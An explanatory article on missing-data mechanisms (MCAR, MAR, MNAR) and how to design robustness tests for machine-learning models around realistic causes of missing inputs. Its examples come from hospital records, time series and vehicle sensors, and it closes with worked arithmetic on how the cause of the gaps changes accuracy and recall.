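# Designing robustness tests for AI around realistic causes of missing information

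## What does it mean for an input to be missing?

In everyday use, a machine-learning model often has to make predictions with some of its inputs missing. To find out how well a model copes, developers usually run a robustness test, in which they delete inputs from complete records and measure how far performance falls. Many of these tests delete inputs at random, but real inputs tend to go missing for a reason. Statisticians have spent about half a century working out which of these reasons an analyst can safely ignore.

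### One blood test and three reasons for its absence

Hospitals might use a model to estimate the chance that an emergency patient will need intensive care within two days. Its inputs are age, pulse, blood pressure and blood lactate, a laboratory value that tends to rise when tissues are short of oxygen. For some patients the lactate field is empty. At one hospital, the laboratory lost the sample. At another, a rule sends only patients over 60 for the test. At a third, a doctor judged that the patient was well and did not order the test.

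The model receives the same record in all three cases, with the lactate value missing, but the missing value supports different conclusions about the patient. If the sample was lost, we can't conclude anything. Under the rule, the patient must be 60 or younger, which the age field already shows. In the third hospital, a clinician examined the patient and was not worried, and no other field records that.

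Some notation makes the difference precise. Let X stand for all the inputs as they would be if nothing were missing, and Y for the outcome, here intensive care or not. The mask, M, is the record of which inputs are absent, with M = 1 for missing and M = 0 for observed. A patient with everything but lactate has the mask (0, 0, 0, 1). The mask splits X into an observed part, X_obs, and a missing part, X_mis. The missingness mechanism is then P(M | X, Y), the probability of each possible mask given the outcome and the full inputs, including those that nobody recorded. (Some authors reverse the coding: Hong, Acharya and colleagues, in *Imputation Free Deep Survival Prediction with Conditional Variational Autoencoders*, write 1 for observed.)

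### Rubin's classes

*Inference and Missing Data* (Rubin, 1976) worked out when an analyst can ignore the process that causes missing data and still draw correct inferences. Nearly everyone in the field now uses a three-way classification of missing-data mechanisms that grew out of that paper.

Under MCAR, missing completely at random, what goes missing is unrelated to any value, observed or not:

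P(M | X, Y) = P(M)

The lost sample fits, provided the laboratory loses samples from sick and healthy patients equally often.

Under MAR, missing at random, what goes missing depends only on values that are observed:

P(M | X, Y) = P(M | X_obs)

Under the over-60 rule, lactate is missing at random (MAR). It is missing with probability 1 for a patient of 45 and with probability 0 for a patient of 75, whatever the result would have been. *Introduction to Missing Data* (Enders, 2022) notes that the name misleads people because the process can be entirely systematic. Values that are MAR can also be hard to fill in. A hospital with this rule has no lactate results from anyone aged 60 or under, so any estimate for a younger patient has to be extrapolated from older ones.

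Under MNAR, missing not at random, what goes missing depends on unobserved values, even after the observed ones are taken into account:

P(M | X, Y) ≠ P(M | X_obs)

The doctor's decision belongs here, although the doctor did not know the lactate value either. The patient's colour, breathing and manner shaped the decision, and those signs correlate with lactate. Of two patients with the same age, pulse and blood pressure, the one with the higher lactate is more likely to look ill and so more likely to get the test. Chen and Heitjan (2023), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Incomplete Data via Unmeasured Confounding*, model missingness this way, through an unmeasured variable that correlates with both the value and its absence. They point out that measuring that variable removes the problem.

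So a hospital that added a field for the doctor's first impression could turn its MNAR gaps into MAR ones, if the field captured what the doctor acted on. Conversely, removing age from the record makes the gaps from the over-60 rule MNAR, because lactate varies with age and the remaining inputs no longer account for the gaps. Enders calls this "MNAR by omission". The same event in the same hospital can therefore fall into different classes, depending on what else the record contains.

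Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013), in *What Is Meant by “Missing at Random”?*, found that the literature used “MAR” for two different conditions. Rubin's original condition applied only to the gaps that actually occurred in one data set, while most later authors required it to hold for every pattern of gaps that could occur. A robustness test concerns future patients, whose gaps are not yet known, so the later, stronger condition is the relevant one.

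For prediction, the practical question is whether the mask adds anything to the observed inputs. Ferrini, Lachi and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GNNs and Missing Features*, who study models for linked records such as sensor networks, split MAR into two conditions for this purpose. Missingness is feature-MAR if P(M | X) = P(M | X_obs), so that the hidden inputs have no influence on the mask. It is label-MAR if P(M | X, Y) = P(M | X), so that the outcome has no influence beyond that of the inputs. When both hold, P(M | X_obs, Y) equals P(M | X_obs), and Bayes's rule gives

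P(Y | X_obs, M) = P(Y | X_obs) × P(M | X_obs, Y) / P(M | X_obs) = P(Y | X_obs)

When both conditions hold, the mask drops out and the missingness is ignorable. The doctor's decision probably breaks both. It is correlated with lactate, and even among patients with equal lactate, those who worried the doctor are likely to fare worse. Such missingness is informative because the empty field helps predict the outcome.

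Label-MAR deserves more attention in prediction than in classical statistics. Missingness that depends on the outcome can still count as MAR in a finished data set, because the outcome is one of the observed values, but the outcome is not yet known when a model makes a prediction at the bedside.

### Rate, arrangement and mechanism

A robustness test usually has a missingness rate, the share of input values that are absent. Enders shows how little this rate determines about which values are missing, using artificial data modelled on 275 patients with chronic pain. Enders deleted half of the depression scores in each of three ways. The first was an electronic coin toss. In the second, patients who felt less control over their pain were more likely to lose their score, with a probability of about 84% at one standard deviation below the average for control and 16% at one above. In the third,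 the probability rose over the same range with the depression score itself, so the remaining scores came mostly from less depressed patients.

Half the scores are missing under each mechanism. An analyst can try to recover the mechanism by comparing patients with and without a score on something observed for everyone, such as perceived control. Under MCAR, where a coin toss decides which scores are missing, the averages nearly agree, at 20.1 and 20.5. Under MAR they are 23.3 for patients with a score and 17.2 for those without, and under MNAR they are 21.5 and 19.1. MAR and MNAR both leave a gap in the same direction. An analyst can use the observed data to rule out MCAR, but not to tell MAR from MNAR.

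Missing values may be scattered or come in blocks. *Impute With Confidence* (2025), on intensive-care time series, simulates periods when many or all variables are missing together because a sensor has come loose or staff have taken the patient to a procedure. In a system with several kinds of input, a whole modality can be missing, such as all the images or all the laboratory results. The arrangement of the gaps does not determine the mechanism that caused them. A cable that fails by pure chance leaves a block of gaps that are MCAR, while a sensor that cuts out at extreme readings can leave scattered gaps that are MNAR.

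Deleting values independently rarely produces blocks of missing values. Suppose one tube of blood supplies five results, and 20% of results are missing. A robustness test that deletes each result separately removes all five from about one patient in 3,000 (0.2⁵ = 0.00032). If a laboratory loses one tube in five, the same share of results is missing, but one patient in five loses all five.

### Marked and silent absence

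The formulas so far assume that the mask is known. That holds for marked absence, where an empty field or a special code shows that something is missing. Even then, the mark can be ambiguous. *Still More Shades of Null* (Khan, Herasymuk and colleagues, 2025) points out that an empty field may stand for a value that is unknown, inapplicable or deliberately withheld. *NANO* (2026) builds one of these distinctions into the way a model reads a table, treating a value that exists but was not recorded differently from a value that does not exist.

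Silent absence leaves no such trace, because the record either holds something that looks like a value or has no place where the value would have gone. *A Catalog of Data Errors* (2026) lists common causes: fields that people must fill in before they know the answer, defaults that nobody changes, and invented entries from users who want privacy. Some of the resulting values are easy to catch, such as a lactate of exactly zero, which is not plausible for a living patient. But a "no" under "history of diabetes" looks the same whether the patient denied it or nobody asked.

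*Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift* (Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton, 2022) reports a large gap in vaccination records at a regional healthcare provider in the United States. Of 121,329 adults tested for COVID-19, 40.5% had a record of vaccination, while public-health data put the true share among adults in the region at between 75.7% and 90.3%. The most likely explanation is that many people were vaccinated elsewhere, such as at a pharmacy or a stadium, and the provider never received the record. The data don't distinguish a vaccinated person without a record from an unvaccinated person.

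Zhou and colleagues proved that if the mask is visible, and missingness is either MCAR or depends only on inputs that are always observed, then the relation between the outcome and the inputs plus mask stays the same when missingness rates change. The best predictor at one hospital is therefore also the best at another that differs only in missingness rates. Without the mask, even under MCAR, the best linear predictor from one site can do arbitrarily worse at another than always guessing the average outcome.

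When information is missing from a language model's prompt, usually nothing shows that it is missing. If a user asks about a headache without mentioning that they take a blood thinner, the prompt has no empty field and reads as complete.

### The standard random-deletion test

A random-deletion test removes inputs by chance, regardless of their values or the outcome. In its usual form it runs as follows.

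1. Take test cases for which all inputs and outcomes are known.
2. Choose a rate p, say 10%, and draw a mask: each value in each case gets M = 1 with probability p, independently of all the others.
3. Blank out the values with M = 1 and fill the gaps in whatever way the model requires, for instance with the average of the column.
4. Run the model and score its predictions against the true outcomes.
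5. Repeat with larger values of p, preferably with several random masks at each.
6. Plot the score against p.

A model's performance can stay flat as inputs are deleted because those inputs carried little information, rather than because the model is robust. Ferrini and colleagues studied three standard benchmarks in which each record is a document and each input marks whether a given word occurs in it. Between 90% and 99% of the entries are zero, so deletion destroys very little information, and every model they tested held up until 85 to 90% of the inputs were gone. On data sets of dense measurements, performance often began to fall at low deletion rates.

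The test takes a few lines of code and some computing time, and it needs no data from the field. Because the tester knows every deleted value, they can check how well a method restored it. The test is also easy to repeat exactly. *Multivariate Time Series Data Imputation via Distributionally Robust Regularization* (2026) deletes 10%, 50% and 90% of values with fixed random seeds, so that every method is tested on an identical test set. Sometimes testers have to start with complete data. Khan and colleagues, who wanted to compare several mechanisms, made their own gaps in complete data because they knew of no data sets with natural gaps whose mechanisms had been documented in the form they needed.

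The test relies on several assumptions, most of them in step 2. It assumes that a dangerously high lactate is as likely to be missing as a normal one, that patients who will deteriorate lose as many inputs as patients who will not, and that losing one result does not make losing a neighbouring result more likely. These assumptions amount to MCAR and a scattered arrangement, and Khan and colleagues write that MCAR rarely holds in practice.

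Researchers make a further assumption when they use the same mechanism in training and testing, as almost all existing studies do, according to Ferrini and colleagues. But hospitals change their forms and replace their equipment, so a model trained on data recorded one way is then used on data recorded another way. Zhou and colleagues call this missingness shift, meaning that the mechanism changes while the patients and their outcomes stay the same.

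### How models handle gaps

The result of any such test also depends on how the model handles missing values. The most common method is imputation, which fills in the missing value with an estimate. The estimate can be as crude as the column average, or it can come from a second model that predicts lactate from the other inputs. Imputation has a clear justification when missingness is ignorable. The ideal prediction would average over all plausible values of the missing input, weighted by their probability given the observed inputs, and a single good estimate approximates that average. The justification is weaker when the value is missing because of the doctor's decision, since an estimate based on tested patients will tend to be too high for those the doctor sent home.

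Another way is to give the model the mask as an extra input. Ferrini and colleagues put a zero in each gap and append M, so the model can learn to ignore the zero when M = 1. *RESCAST-100K* (2026), a data set for forecasting household energy use, includes a similar indicator to distinguish missing readings from real zeros. Other designs encode the same information differently. *Knockout* (2024) recommends a placeholder outside the range of real values, such as −1 for a score between 0 and 1. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) describes how some decision trees send records with a gap down a default branch. *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (2026), a recent model for tables, accepts empty fields directly, and its training tables contain both random gaps and structured ones, including columns that lack their highest or lowest values.

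In the hospital example, the mask doesn't help the model when the laboratory loses samples. It doesn't help under the over-60 rule either, because age is already an input. It does help when doctors choose whom to test, because the model can then infer their judgement from the empty field. That gain lasts only as long as doctors keep ordering tests in the same way, and it disappears if the hospital starts testing everybody.

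A developer can also train a separate model for each pattern of missing inputs, for example one for patients with a lactate result and another for patients without. Each model is trained only on records with its own pattern, so the second model's predictions reflect whatever the doctor's choice not to test implies about those patients, and neither model needs an invented value. This becomes impractical when many inputs can be missing, because ten such inputs produce 1,024 possible patterns and twenty produce more than a million, most of which would have few training cases or none. The approach suits systems with a few fixed patterns, such as a chain of clinics where some have a laboratory and the rest do not.

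## Why do inputs go missing in real use?

Real hospital records have gaps like the one in the invented example, where a doctor skips a lactate test because the patient looks well. Data from phones, financial markets and vehicles also have gaps with identifiable causes. To build a realistic deletion test for any of these settings, a tester needs to know what determines which inputs go missing, whether several disappear together, and whether the pattern is likely to change.

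### Which patients get a blood test

Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, studied records from 2001 to 2006 for 669,452 patients of two large Boston hospitals. They measured how well each of 272 common laboratory tests predicted whether a patient was alive three years later. Their first model left out the test result and used only the patient's age, sex and race, and whether the patient had had the test in the last year of the records. The mask shows the last of these inputs.

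For 233 of the 272 tests, whether a patient had the test was linked to survival. For 211 of these, patients who had the test were more likely to die than patients of the same age, sex and race who had not. For the other 22, patients who had the test were more likely to survive. These include cholesterol and prostate tests, which the two hospitals typically ordered at routine check-ups. A missing result can therefore be linked to either better or worse survival. A missing blood-gas result suggests that nobody was very worried about the patient, while a missing cholesterol result may mean that the patient does not come for check-ups. A simulation that deletes more values from healthier patients would reverse the real pattern for cholesterol tests.

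For example, about a third of the patients had their white blood cells counted, and 92.9% of them were alive three years later, compared with 95.0% of all patients. Part of the difference arises because older people have the test more often. With age, sex and race held equal, the odds of death were still 1.45 times as high for patients who had the test as for those who did not.

Agniel and colleagues then compared how well a test's result and its timing predicted survival. Timing meant the hour, the day of the week and, for patients with two tests of the same kind, the interval between them. For these pairs of tests, the result or the timing improved the prediction for 174 kinds of test, and timing was the better predictor for 118 of them. Of the patients with a normal white cell count at 4 am, 85.4% survived. Patients tested at 4 pm survived more often, even if their count was abnormally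 low (93.0%) or high (91.4%). Only 78.9% survived among patients who had a normal count less than a day after their previous test, presumably because doctors seldom repeat a test that quickly unless they think the patient is ill. For lactate, the result predicted survival better than the timing did, and the two together did better than either alone.

These comparisons probably exaggerate how much timing would add to a full clinical model. Agniel and colleagues deliberately kept their models simple, using one kind of test at a time and no diagnoses, drugs or medical history. A model with those inputs would already have some of the information that timing provides. Some of the timing effect may also be biological, because certain laboratory values rise and fall over the day.

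Hospital routine also makes the timing of a test harder to interpret. According to the review *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*, staff usually collect blood early in the morning so that the results are ready for the ward round three or four hours later. Patients with worrying symptoms are more likely to have tests outside that window. A test at 4 am may therefore mean that a doctor was worried, or only that the patient was staying in the hospital. Agniel and colleagues found that the difference between inpatients and everyone else explained some, but not all, of the link between the hour of a test and survival. The review also describes an apparent 24-hour rhythm in the glucose of critically ill patients, which researchers first attributed to the body clock. Later work traced at least part of the rhythm to staff taking more measurements from sicker patients.

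Sicker patients generally have fuller records. *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) compared the records of 10,000 patients who had received anaesthesia with the grade that anaesthetists use for a patient's overall health. Patients in class 4, who have severe, life-threatening disease, had laboratory results on about five times as many days as the healthy patients in class 1, and medication orders on nearly seven times as many. The standard random-deletion test starts by selecting cases with complete inputs, which in a hospital tends to select sicker patients. The test then measures how a model copes with gaps in the records of the people who usually have the fewest gaps.

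Laboratory values also go missing in groups. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* covers 39 blood values from a university hospital's records, and routine panels rarely measured all of them at once. When a clinician orders one panel and not another, the values measured only by the second panel are all missing together.

Distance and payments can also affect which inputs are missing, apart from any judgement about the patient's health. Agniel and colleagues cite dozens of studies in which cancer patients who lived far from a treatment centre had fewer screenings and worse outcomes. They also cite a study of general practices in which payments for depression screening greatly increased the number of new diagnoses. This was a silent missingness shift, because a model trained on the older records would have treated unscreened patients as free of depression.

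### When a whole kind of record is absent

A hospital record can also lack an entire modality. Liang, Pan and Xiong (2025), in *Causal Representation Learning from Multimodal Clinical Records under Non-Random Modality Missingness*, distinguished four modalities in MIMIC-IV, a large public database of hospital records: structured data (such as diagnoses and laboratory values), chest X-rays, radiology reports and discharge summaries. The published version of the study covered 20,000 adults with a single stay in intensive care. All of them had structured data, but 24.5% had no discharge summary, 15% had no radiology report and 74% had no chest X-ray. Patients with more complete records were more likely to return to hospital and to need intensive care after discharge.

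In a later revision, Liang and colleagues drew a different sample of 20,000, this time from adults who left hospital alive after their first recorded admission, whether or not they had been in intensive care. The share without a discharge summary rose to 35% and the share without an X-ray to 93%, so even within one database, the missingness rate depends heavily on which patients a researcher includes. Only 1,293 patients had all four modalities. Of these, 20.7% were back in hospital within 30 days, compared with 13.3% of the rest, and 7.1% needed intensive care within 90 days, compared with 3.2%.

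The counts in the revision also show how strongly the gaps cluster. About 35% of patients lacked a discharge summary and 36% lacked a radiology report. If these losses were independent, about 12.7% of patients would lack both, but 23.7% did, almost twice as many. In the intensive-care sample, 10.5% lacked both, nearly three times the 3.7% expected under independence. X-rays also clustered with text. Of the patients who had an X-ray, 95% also had both kinds of text, compared with 53% of the whole sample. A test that randomly deleted each modality as often as it is missing in the data would therefore produce far too few patients with only structured data.

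Liang and colleagues attribute much of the pattern to doctors, who order more imaging and write more about patients with severe or complicated conditions. But the way the database was assembled also contributes. Its X-rays cover only 2011 to 2016 and only patients who had a chest X-ray in the emergency department, so a patient admitted in 2018 has no image in the data, whatever the doctor ordered. Everyone with a complete record has been through the emergency department, and may be more likely to be readmitted for that reason alone. The difference in readmission rates therefore reflects both clinical judgement and the limits of the database. A hospital using the model on its own patients would have its own X-rays, so part of the missingness the model learned from would disappear.

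*ICYM2I* (2025) lists other reasons that modalities go missing outside hospitals: privacy concerns, the cost of collecting the data and users' preferences. It adds that a developer with complete training data may still face sensor failures in use. People who deliberately withhold information need separate treatment, as do language model users who leave out facts because they do not realise the facts matter.

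### Nine causes of gaps in time series

*TIME-IMM* (2025) offers a broader classification for data collected over time. Each of its nine data sets illustrates one cause of irregular records. The causes fall into three groups: triggers, which are events that must happen before a value is recorded; constraints, which limit when recording is possible; and faults, which disrupt a schedule meant to be regular.

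| Group | Cause | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Triggers | Only notable events produce a record | Protests and political crises around the world |
| Triggers | Sampling speeds up with activity | Software projects on GitHub, with dense records in busy periods |
| Triggers | A person decides to measure | Vital signs of hospital patients |
| Constraints | Fixed operating hours | Share prices, recorded while markets are open |
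| Constraints | Limited resources | Readings from a computing cluster, recorded only while jobs run |
| Constraints | People's schedules | Sensor data from students' smartphones |
| Faults | Unplanned gaps | Weekly US flu reports that some providers fail to send |
| Faults | Delays and uneven timing | Records of network traffic |
| Faults | Sources that are out of step | Air-quality sensors that report at different rates |

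With a trigger, whether data go missing depends on what the data describe. A quiet software project produces few records, so a long gap is evidence of low activity. With a constraint, whether data go missing often depends on something observable, such as the time of day or the state of a machine. For example, a model given the trading calendar can account for every night and weekend gap in a series of share prices.

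*TIME-IMM* suggests that unplanned gaps are usually treated as MCAR or MAR, while intended gaps are often MNAR. This is a useful starting point, but there are exceptions in both directions. A stock exchange closes on purpose, yet its closing hours depend only on the clock, so the gaps are MAR for any model that knows the time. Clinics don't plan to miss their weekly flu reports, but if they miss them because they are overwhelmed by flu patients, the missing counts will tend to be high, and the gaps are MNAR.

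The pattern of the gaps does not settle the question either. The collection includes a measure of how evenly the observations in each data set are spread over time. If p₁, …, p_K are the shares of all observations that fall into K equal periods, a measure of this kind is

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p_K log p_K) / log K

The score equals 1 when every period has the same share of observations and 0 when all observations fall into one period. The hospital data, from 20 patients, score 0.66 because clinicians take many measurements in some periods and few in others. The other eight data sets score above 0.95, including the share prices, the flu reports and the network records, whose gaps come from closing times, missing reports and system delays. A tester who copied only the spread of observations over time could not distinguish these causes.

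The smartphone data are the closest of the nine to data from a watch or fitness band. Their gaps follow sleep, classes and daily routine, and the time of day and day of the week help to predict them. Wearable devices also have their own causes of missing data. When people take a watch off to charge it, all its sensors stop giving useful readings at once. A loose strap can spoil the optical pulse reading while the motion sensor keeps working. Whether the lost values differ from the recorded ones depends on when these gaps happen. If the wearer charges the watch at the same hour every evening, the time of day explains most of the gap. If the strap slips mainly during hard exercise, the missing heart rates will be higher than the recorded ones. A new job or an illness can change the wearer's routine within days, which also changes the mechanism behind the gaps.

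### Cameras, radar and lidar in bad weather

In vehicles, the causes are mostly physical. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, reviewed research on the faults of cameras, radar and lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. They sorted the faults by origin into five categories:

- **Hardware:** parts break or wear out, as when an ageing laser shortens the range of a lidar.
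- **Environmental:** rain, fog, dirt or glare interferes with the signal.
- **Calibration:** vibration or heat shifts a sensor out of alignment.
- **Software:** a driver crashes and the data stop, or a filter in the sensor discards valid detections.
- **Synergistic:** several faults combine, as when moisture enters through a cracked lens and condenses.

Many of these problems remove data, and the losses depend on the scene. But a misaligned camera still delivers a full image, and radar reflections can add objects that do not exist.

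Fog is a good example. In a simple textbook model, the strength of a lidar echo from an object at distance r is proportional to

ρ × e^(−2αr) / r²

Here ρ is the share of the light that the object reflects, and α describes how strongly the air weakens the beam. The factor of 2 accounts for the light travelling to the object and back. In clear air α is close to zero. In a moderate fog with α = 0.01 per metre, the exponential term removes 33% of the echo from an object 20 metres away, but 86% of the echo from one at 100 metres. If the remaining echo is too weak for the detector, the point is missing. Distant objects therefore vanish first, and at any distance dark objects vanish before bright ones. The review describes how fog, rain and snow reduce the range of a lidar and the density of its points, and how dark surfaces may return too little light to register.

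These losses are missing not at random (MNAR), because the chance of losing a point depends on the distance that the lidar would have measured. They can also go unnoticed, because a lidar that receives no echo from a dark car produces the same output as one pointed at empty space. Deleting lidar points at random removes the same proportion of nearby and distant points, and usually leaves enough of them to show that something is there.

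Weather also affects several sensors at once. Possenti and colleagues list rain, snow and dirt as problems for cameras, lidar and radar. Fog affects cameras and lidar, while radar copes well with poor visibility. Suppose it is foggy for 4% of driving time, and the camera and lidar each fail 50% of the time in fog and 1% of the time otherwise. Each sensor then fails about 3% of the time overall. If the failures were independent, both sensors would fail together about 0.09% of the time. But because fog makes both more likely to fail, they fail together about 1% of the time, more than ten times as often, even if their failures are independent within each kind of weather.

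The faults also differ in how long they last, and the taxonomy separates permanent faults from intermittent and transient ones. Glare may pass when the car turns a corner, dirt stays until someone cleans it off, and a laser loses power gradually as it ages. A car's missingness mechanism can therefore change between two streets, between seasons and over the life of the vehicle. Testers can use the review by Possenti and colleagues to identify which sensors are likely to fail together, but they need another source for the probabilities, because the review does not estimate how often each fault occurs on the road.

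### Losses that are close to random

Some inputs go missing for reasons that have little to do with their values. A busy network, for example, usually drops packets of data regardless of the readings inside them. For a sensor that sends one temperature reading a minute over a shared network, it may be reasonable to assume that readings are missing completely at random (MCAR). The pattern of gaps still matters, because congestion tends to cause losses in bursts, so several readings in a row may disappear. The assumption fails if the event being measured causes the congestion, as when a fire sets off hundreds of sensors at once and the readings from the fire become the most likely to be lost.

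A dead pixel in a camera is another example. Its failure depends on the chip, not on the scene. But the pixel stays dead, so the same spot is missing from every image, and it shows up as a fixed dark or bright dot rather than as a marked gap. Drawing a new random mask for each image would correctly make the missing pixels independent of the scene, but it wouldn't keep the same pixel missing from every image.

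Hospitals have some candidates too. For 39 of the 272 laboratory tests, Agniel and colleagues found no significant link between having the test and survival. They could have missed modest links, because they used a strict threshold to allow for the many comparisons and some of the tests had been ordered for little more than 1,000 patients. Having a test can also be unrelated to survival but related to the outcome that a particular model predicts.

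### Records seldom show the reason

Almost all of this evidence is limited because records show that a value is missing but rarely show why. Agniel and colleagues note that different clinical situations can produce similar patterns of test orders for different reasons. They also expect the patterns to differ between hospitals and change over time, and their data are now about twenty years old. A tester can use the general finding that test orders reflect illness, but should not apply the 2006 pattern of missing values from two Boston hospitals to patients elsewhere.

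A model can describe which inputs are missing without explaining why. In the published version of their study, Liang and colleagues argued that their model had learned the clinical reasons for incomplete records. As part of the evidence, they showed that they could recover each original mask from the model's internal summary of it with 92.3% accuracy. But the model computes that summary from the mask, and they had trained it to preserve the mask, so the check would have succeeded even if a coin toss had decided which records were missing. They also reported a correlation of 0.67 between features of these summaries and readmission rates. They are more cautious in the revision, where they call the relationship descriptive and warn that it is sensitive to the very small groups of patients with images.

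The missing value is usually unknown. Hospital records can show that patients without a lactate result did better than patients with one, but not what the missing results would have been. Without those values, a tester cannot tell whether the data are missing at random (MAR) or missing not at random (MNAR).

Sometimes an outside source can fill the gap. *An evaluation of the impact of missing deaths on overall survival analyses* compared a database of patients with advanced lung cancer against a national register of deaths. The missing item was an outcome, not an input, but the same method would work for either. Among patients whose death the database had missed, 39% had their last recorded activity within a month of dying, and 74% within four months. For many of these patients, the records stopped because they were dying, so an analyst who assumed they had left the database by chance would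 have been badly wrong. The missing deaths had a small effect on results from the real database, overstating median survival by about half a month for patients on platinum-based chemotherapy. The error grew to 2.2 months in a simulated version that captured only 72.5% of deaths, and to 3.3 months in one that captured only 63.4%.

Vehicles offer a similar opportunity, because radar keeps working in most fog and can reveal some of the objects that the camera and lidar missed. Radar has its own faults and gives a coarser picture, so the comparison is only partial, but testers can use it to check whether the missed objects really were the distant ones.

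## When does the cause of missing data change a system's performance?

The reason inputs go missing can change how well a system performs, even when the missingness rate stays the same. Knowing the reason is useful to a tester only when it affects performance. A small invented example shows this effect, and most of the theory follows from the same arithmetic.

### One missingness rate, three results

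A hospital screens 1,000 patients for a disease that 200 of them have. Its only test is right for 90% of sick patients and 90% of healthy ones. A simple model predicts "sick" after a positive result and "healthy" after a negative one. If there is no result, it predicts "healthy", because most patients are. With all 1,000 results, the model classifies 900 patients correctly and detects 180 of the 200 sick ones.

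Suppose the laboratory lost 300 results at random. About 60 of them belong to sick patients and 240 to healthy ones. The model detects 126 of the 140 sick patients who still have a result. It correctly classifies 504 of the 560 healthy patients with a result and all 240 without one. Its accuracy is (126 + 504 + 240) / 1,000 = 87%, and its recall, the share of sick patients it detects, is 126 / 200 = 63%.

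The same number of results could be missing for other reasons. Perhaps the test requires effort that very ill patients cannot manage, so 90% of the sick and 15% of the healthy have no result. Or perhaps doctors order the test mainly for patients they are worried about, so only 10% of the sick but 35% of the healthy have no result.

| Cause | Sick patients without a result | Healthy patients without a result | Accuracy | Recall | Chance of disease if the result is missing |
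|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The laboratory loses results at random | 60 of 200 | 240 of 800 | 87% | 63% | 20% |
| Very ill patients cannot take the test | 180 of 200 | 120 of 800 | 75% | 9% | 60% |
| Doctors test the patients who worry them | 20 of 200 | 280 of 800 | 91% | 81% | 6.7% |

A robustness test that deletes 30% of patients' test results at random would give the figures in the top row. Those figures far overstate the model's accuracy if very ill patients cannot take the test, and understate it if doctors choose whom to test. When doctors choose, the model is more accurate than it is on complete data, because guessing "healthy" is right for 93% of the untested patients, while the test is right for only 90%. When very ill patients go untested, the model is less accurate than calling everyone healthy, which is right 80% of the time.

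Let a be the share of sick patients without a result. At a missingness rate of 30%,

accuracy = 0.93 − 0.20a

recall = 0.90 × (1 − a)

Random deletion sets a to 0.30, but a can take any value from 0 to 1 when the missingness rate is 30%. Recall changes four and a half times as fast as accuracy, so a tester who reports only accuracy will miss most of the loss in performance.

### The best possible prediction

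The best guess for a patient without a result depends on why the result is missing, as the last column of the table shows. If results are lost at random, patients without one are as likely to be sick as anyone else. If very ill patients cannot take the test, 180 of the 300 patients without a result are sick, so "sick" is the better guess.

The cause also changes how likely a patient is to be sick given a recorded result. If very ill patients cannot take the test, only 20 of the 700 tested patients are sick. Positive results then come from 18 sick patients and 68 healthy ones, so a patient who tests positive has a 21% chance of being sick, compared with 69% under random loss. A model at this hospital would be most accurate if it predicted "sick" for every patient without a result and "healthy" for every patient with one, even a positive one. It would be right about 860 patients instead of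 750.

In general, the prediction with the lowest average squared error is

E[Y | X_obs, M]

This is the average outcome among cases with the same observed inputs and the same mask. If Y is 1 for sick and 0 for healthy, it equals the probability of disease. Rockenschaub, Xian and colleagues (2024), in *Robust prediction under missingness shifts*, split this best predictor into two parts:

E[Y | X_obs, M] = ∫ f*(X_obs, X_mis) × p(X_mis | X_obs, M) dX_mis

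Here f* is the prediction from complete inputs. The other factor is the probability of each possible value of the missing inputs, given the observed inputs and the mask, so the best prediction is the average of f* weighted by these probabilities. This formula requires that the mask not depend on the outcome once all the inputs are known. The screening example violates that condition because the disease determines who goes untested, but E[Y | X_obs, M] is still the best predictor.

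### Predicting an outcome and estimating a relationship

The hospital can find the 60% figure without assuming that the data are at least MAR, as statisticians usually want before they trust an estimate from incomplete records. It only has to look up what share of past patients without a result turned out to be sick, and doesn't need to know what their tests would have shown.

*Prediction with Missing Data* (Catoire, Genuer and Proust-Lima, 2026) explains why some methods that statisticians regard as biased, such as training a separate model for each pattern of gaps, can give optimal predictions under any missingness mechanism, including MNAR. These methods estimate P(Y | X_obs, M), which uses the mask M as well as the observed values, while classical methods estimate P(Y | X_obs).

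One example is a model that predicts brain injury from a patient's use of blood thinners. Someone with a serious brain injury may be unable to say what they take, so an injury is more likely when the answer is missing than when the patient gives any answer.

In the screening example, the two targets differ for a patient with a positive test. If everyone took the test, 69% of those with a positive result would be sick. Among the patients who actually take it, 21% of those with a positive result are sick. A researcher studying the test wants the first figure, and a doctor treating a patient at this hospital wants the second.

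The doctor's figure is easier to estimate because every recorded value comes with its mask. The researcher's figure also involves patients whose values nobody recorded. If X₁ can be missing and X₂ is always observed, then

P(Y | X₁, X₂) = P(Y, M₁ = 0 | X₁, X₂) + P(Y, M₁ = 1 | X₁, X₂)

The last term concerns patients who have a particular value of X₁ but no record of it. Estimating it requires a further assumption, no matter how much data is available.

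MAR is enough, and Catoire and colleagues prove that a weaker condition is also enough for training records with known outcomes. This condition requires that the missing values not affect the mask among patients with the same observed inputs and the same outcome. They add conditions on how outcomes go missing. The screening example meets the weaker condition, so the researcher can assume that untested sick patients would have tested positive as often as tested sick patients, make the same assumption for healthy patients, and recover the 69%.

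Whether incomplete records can be discarded also depends on whether the goal is to make predictions or to estimate a relationship. A model trained only on complete records gives the right predictions for future patients with complete records, whatever the missingness mechanism, provided the mechanism stays the same. For estimating a relationship, Catoire and colleagues treat discarding incomplete records as valid only under MCAR, but Rockenschaub and colleagues note that it also works when missingness depends on the inputs, even unobserved ones, but not also on the outcome.

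Catoire and colleagues' simulations, with two inputs and five missingness mechanisms, agreed with their theory. Under all five mechanisms, using a separate model for each pattern of missing inputs came close to the best prediction that uses the mask. Multiple imputation, which fills each gap several times with different plausible values, came close to the best prediction without the mask only under the three mechanisms that met the conditions. Under the other two, it matched neither of these best predictions.

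### When the mechanism changes

So far, the hospital's practice has stayed the same between training and use. If it changes, the main question is whether the best predictor changes too. Zhou and colleagues answered this for visible gaps that are MCAR or depend only on inputs that are always observed. Rockenschaub and colleagues state more generally that the best predictor stays the same for every mask if missingness is ignorable both before and after the shift.

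When missingness is ignorable, the mask adds no information about the outcome beyond the observed inputs, so the best predictor is E[Y | X_obs], the average outcome given those inputs. A missingness shift changes neither the patients nor their outcomes, so this average is the same under any ignorable mechanism.

If missingness is non-ignorable before or after the shift, the guarantee no longer holds, although parts of the predictor may still work by chance. Suppose the screening hospital switches to an easier version of its test, and the share of patients without a result falls by half in both groups, from 90% to 45% of the sick and from 15% to 7.5% of the healthy. The chance of disease given a missing result is still 60%, but the chance of disease given a positive result rises from 21% to 57%, so the best prediction for patients who test positive changes from "healthy" to "sick".

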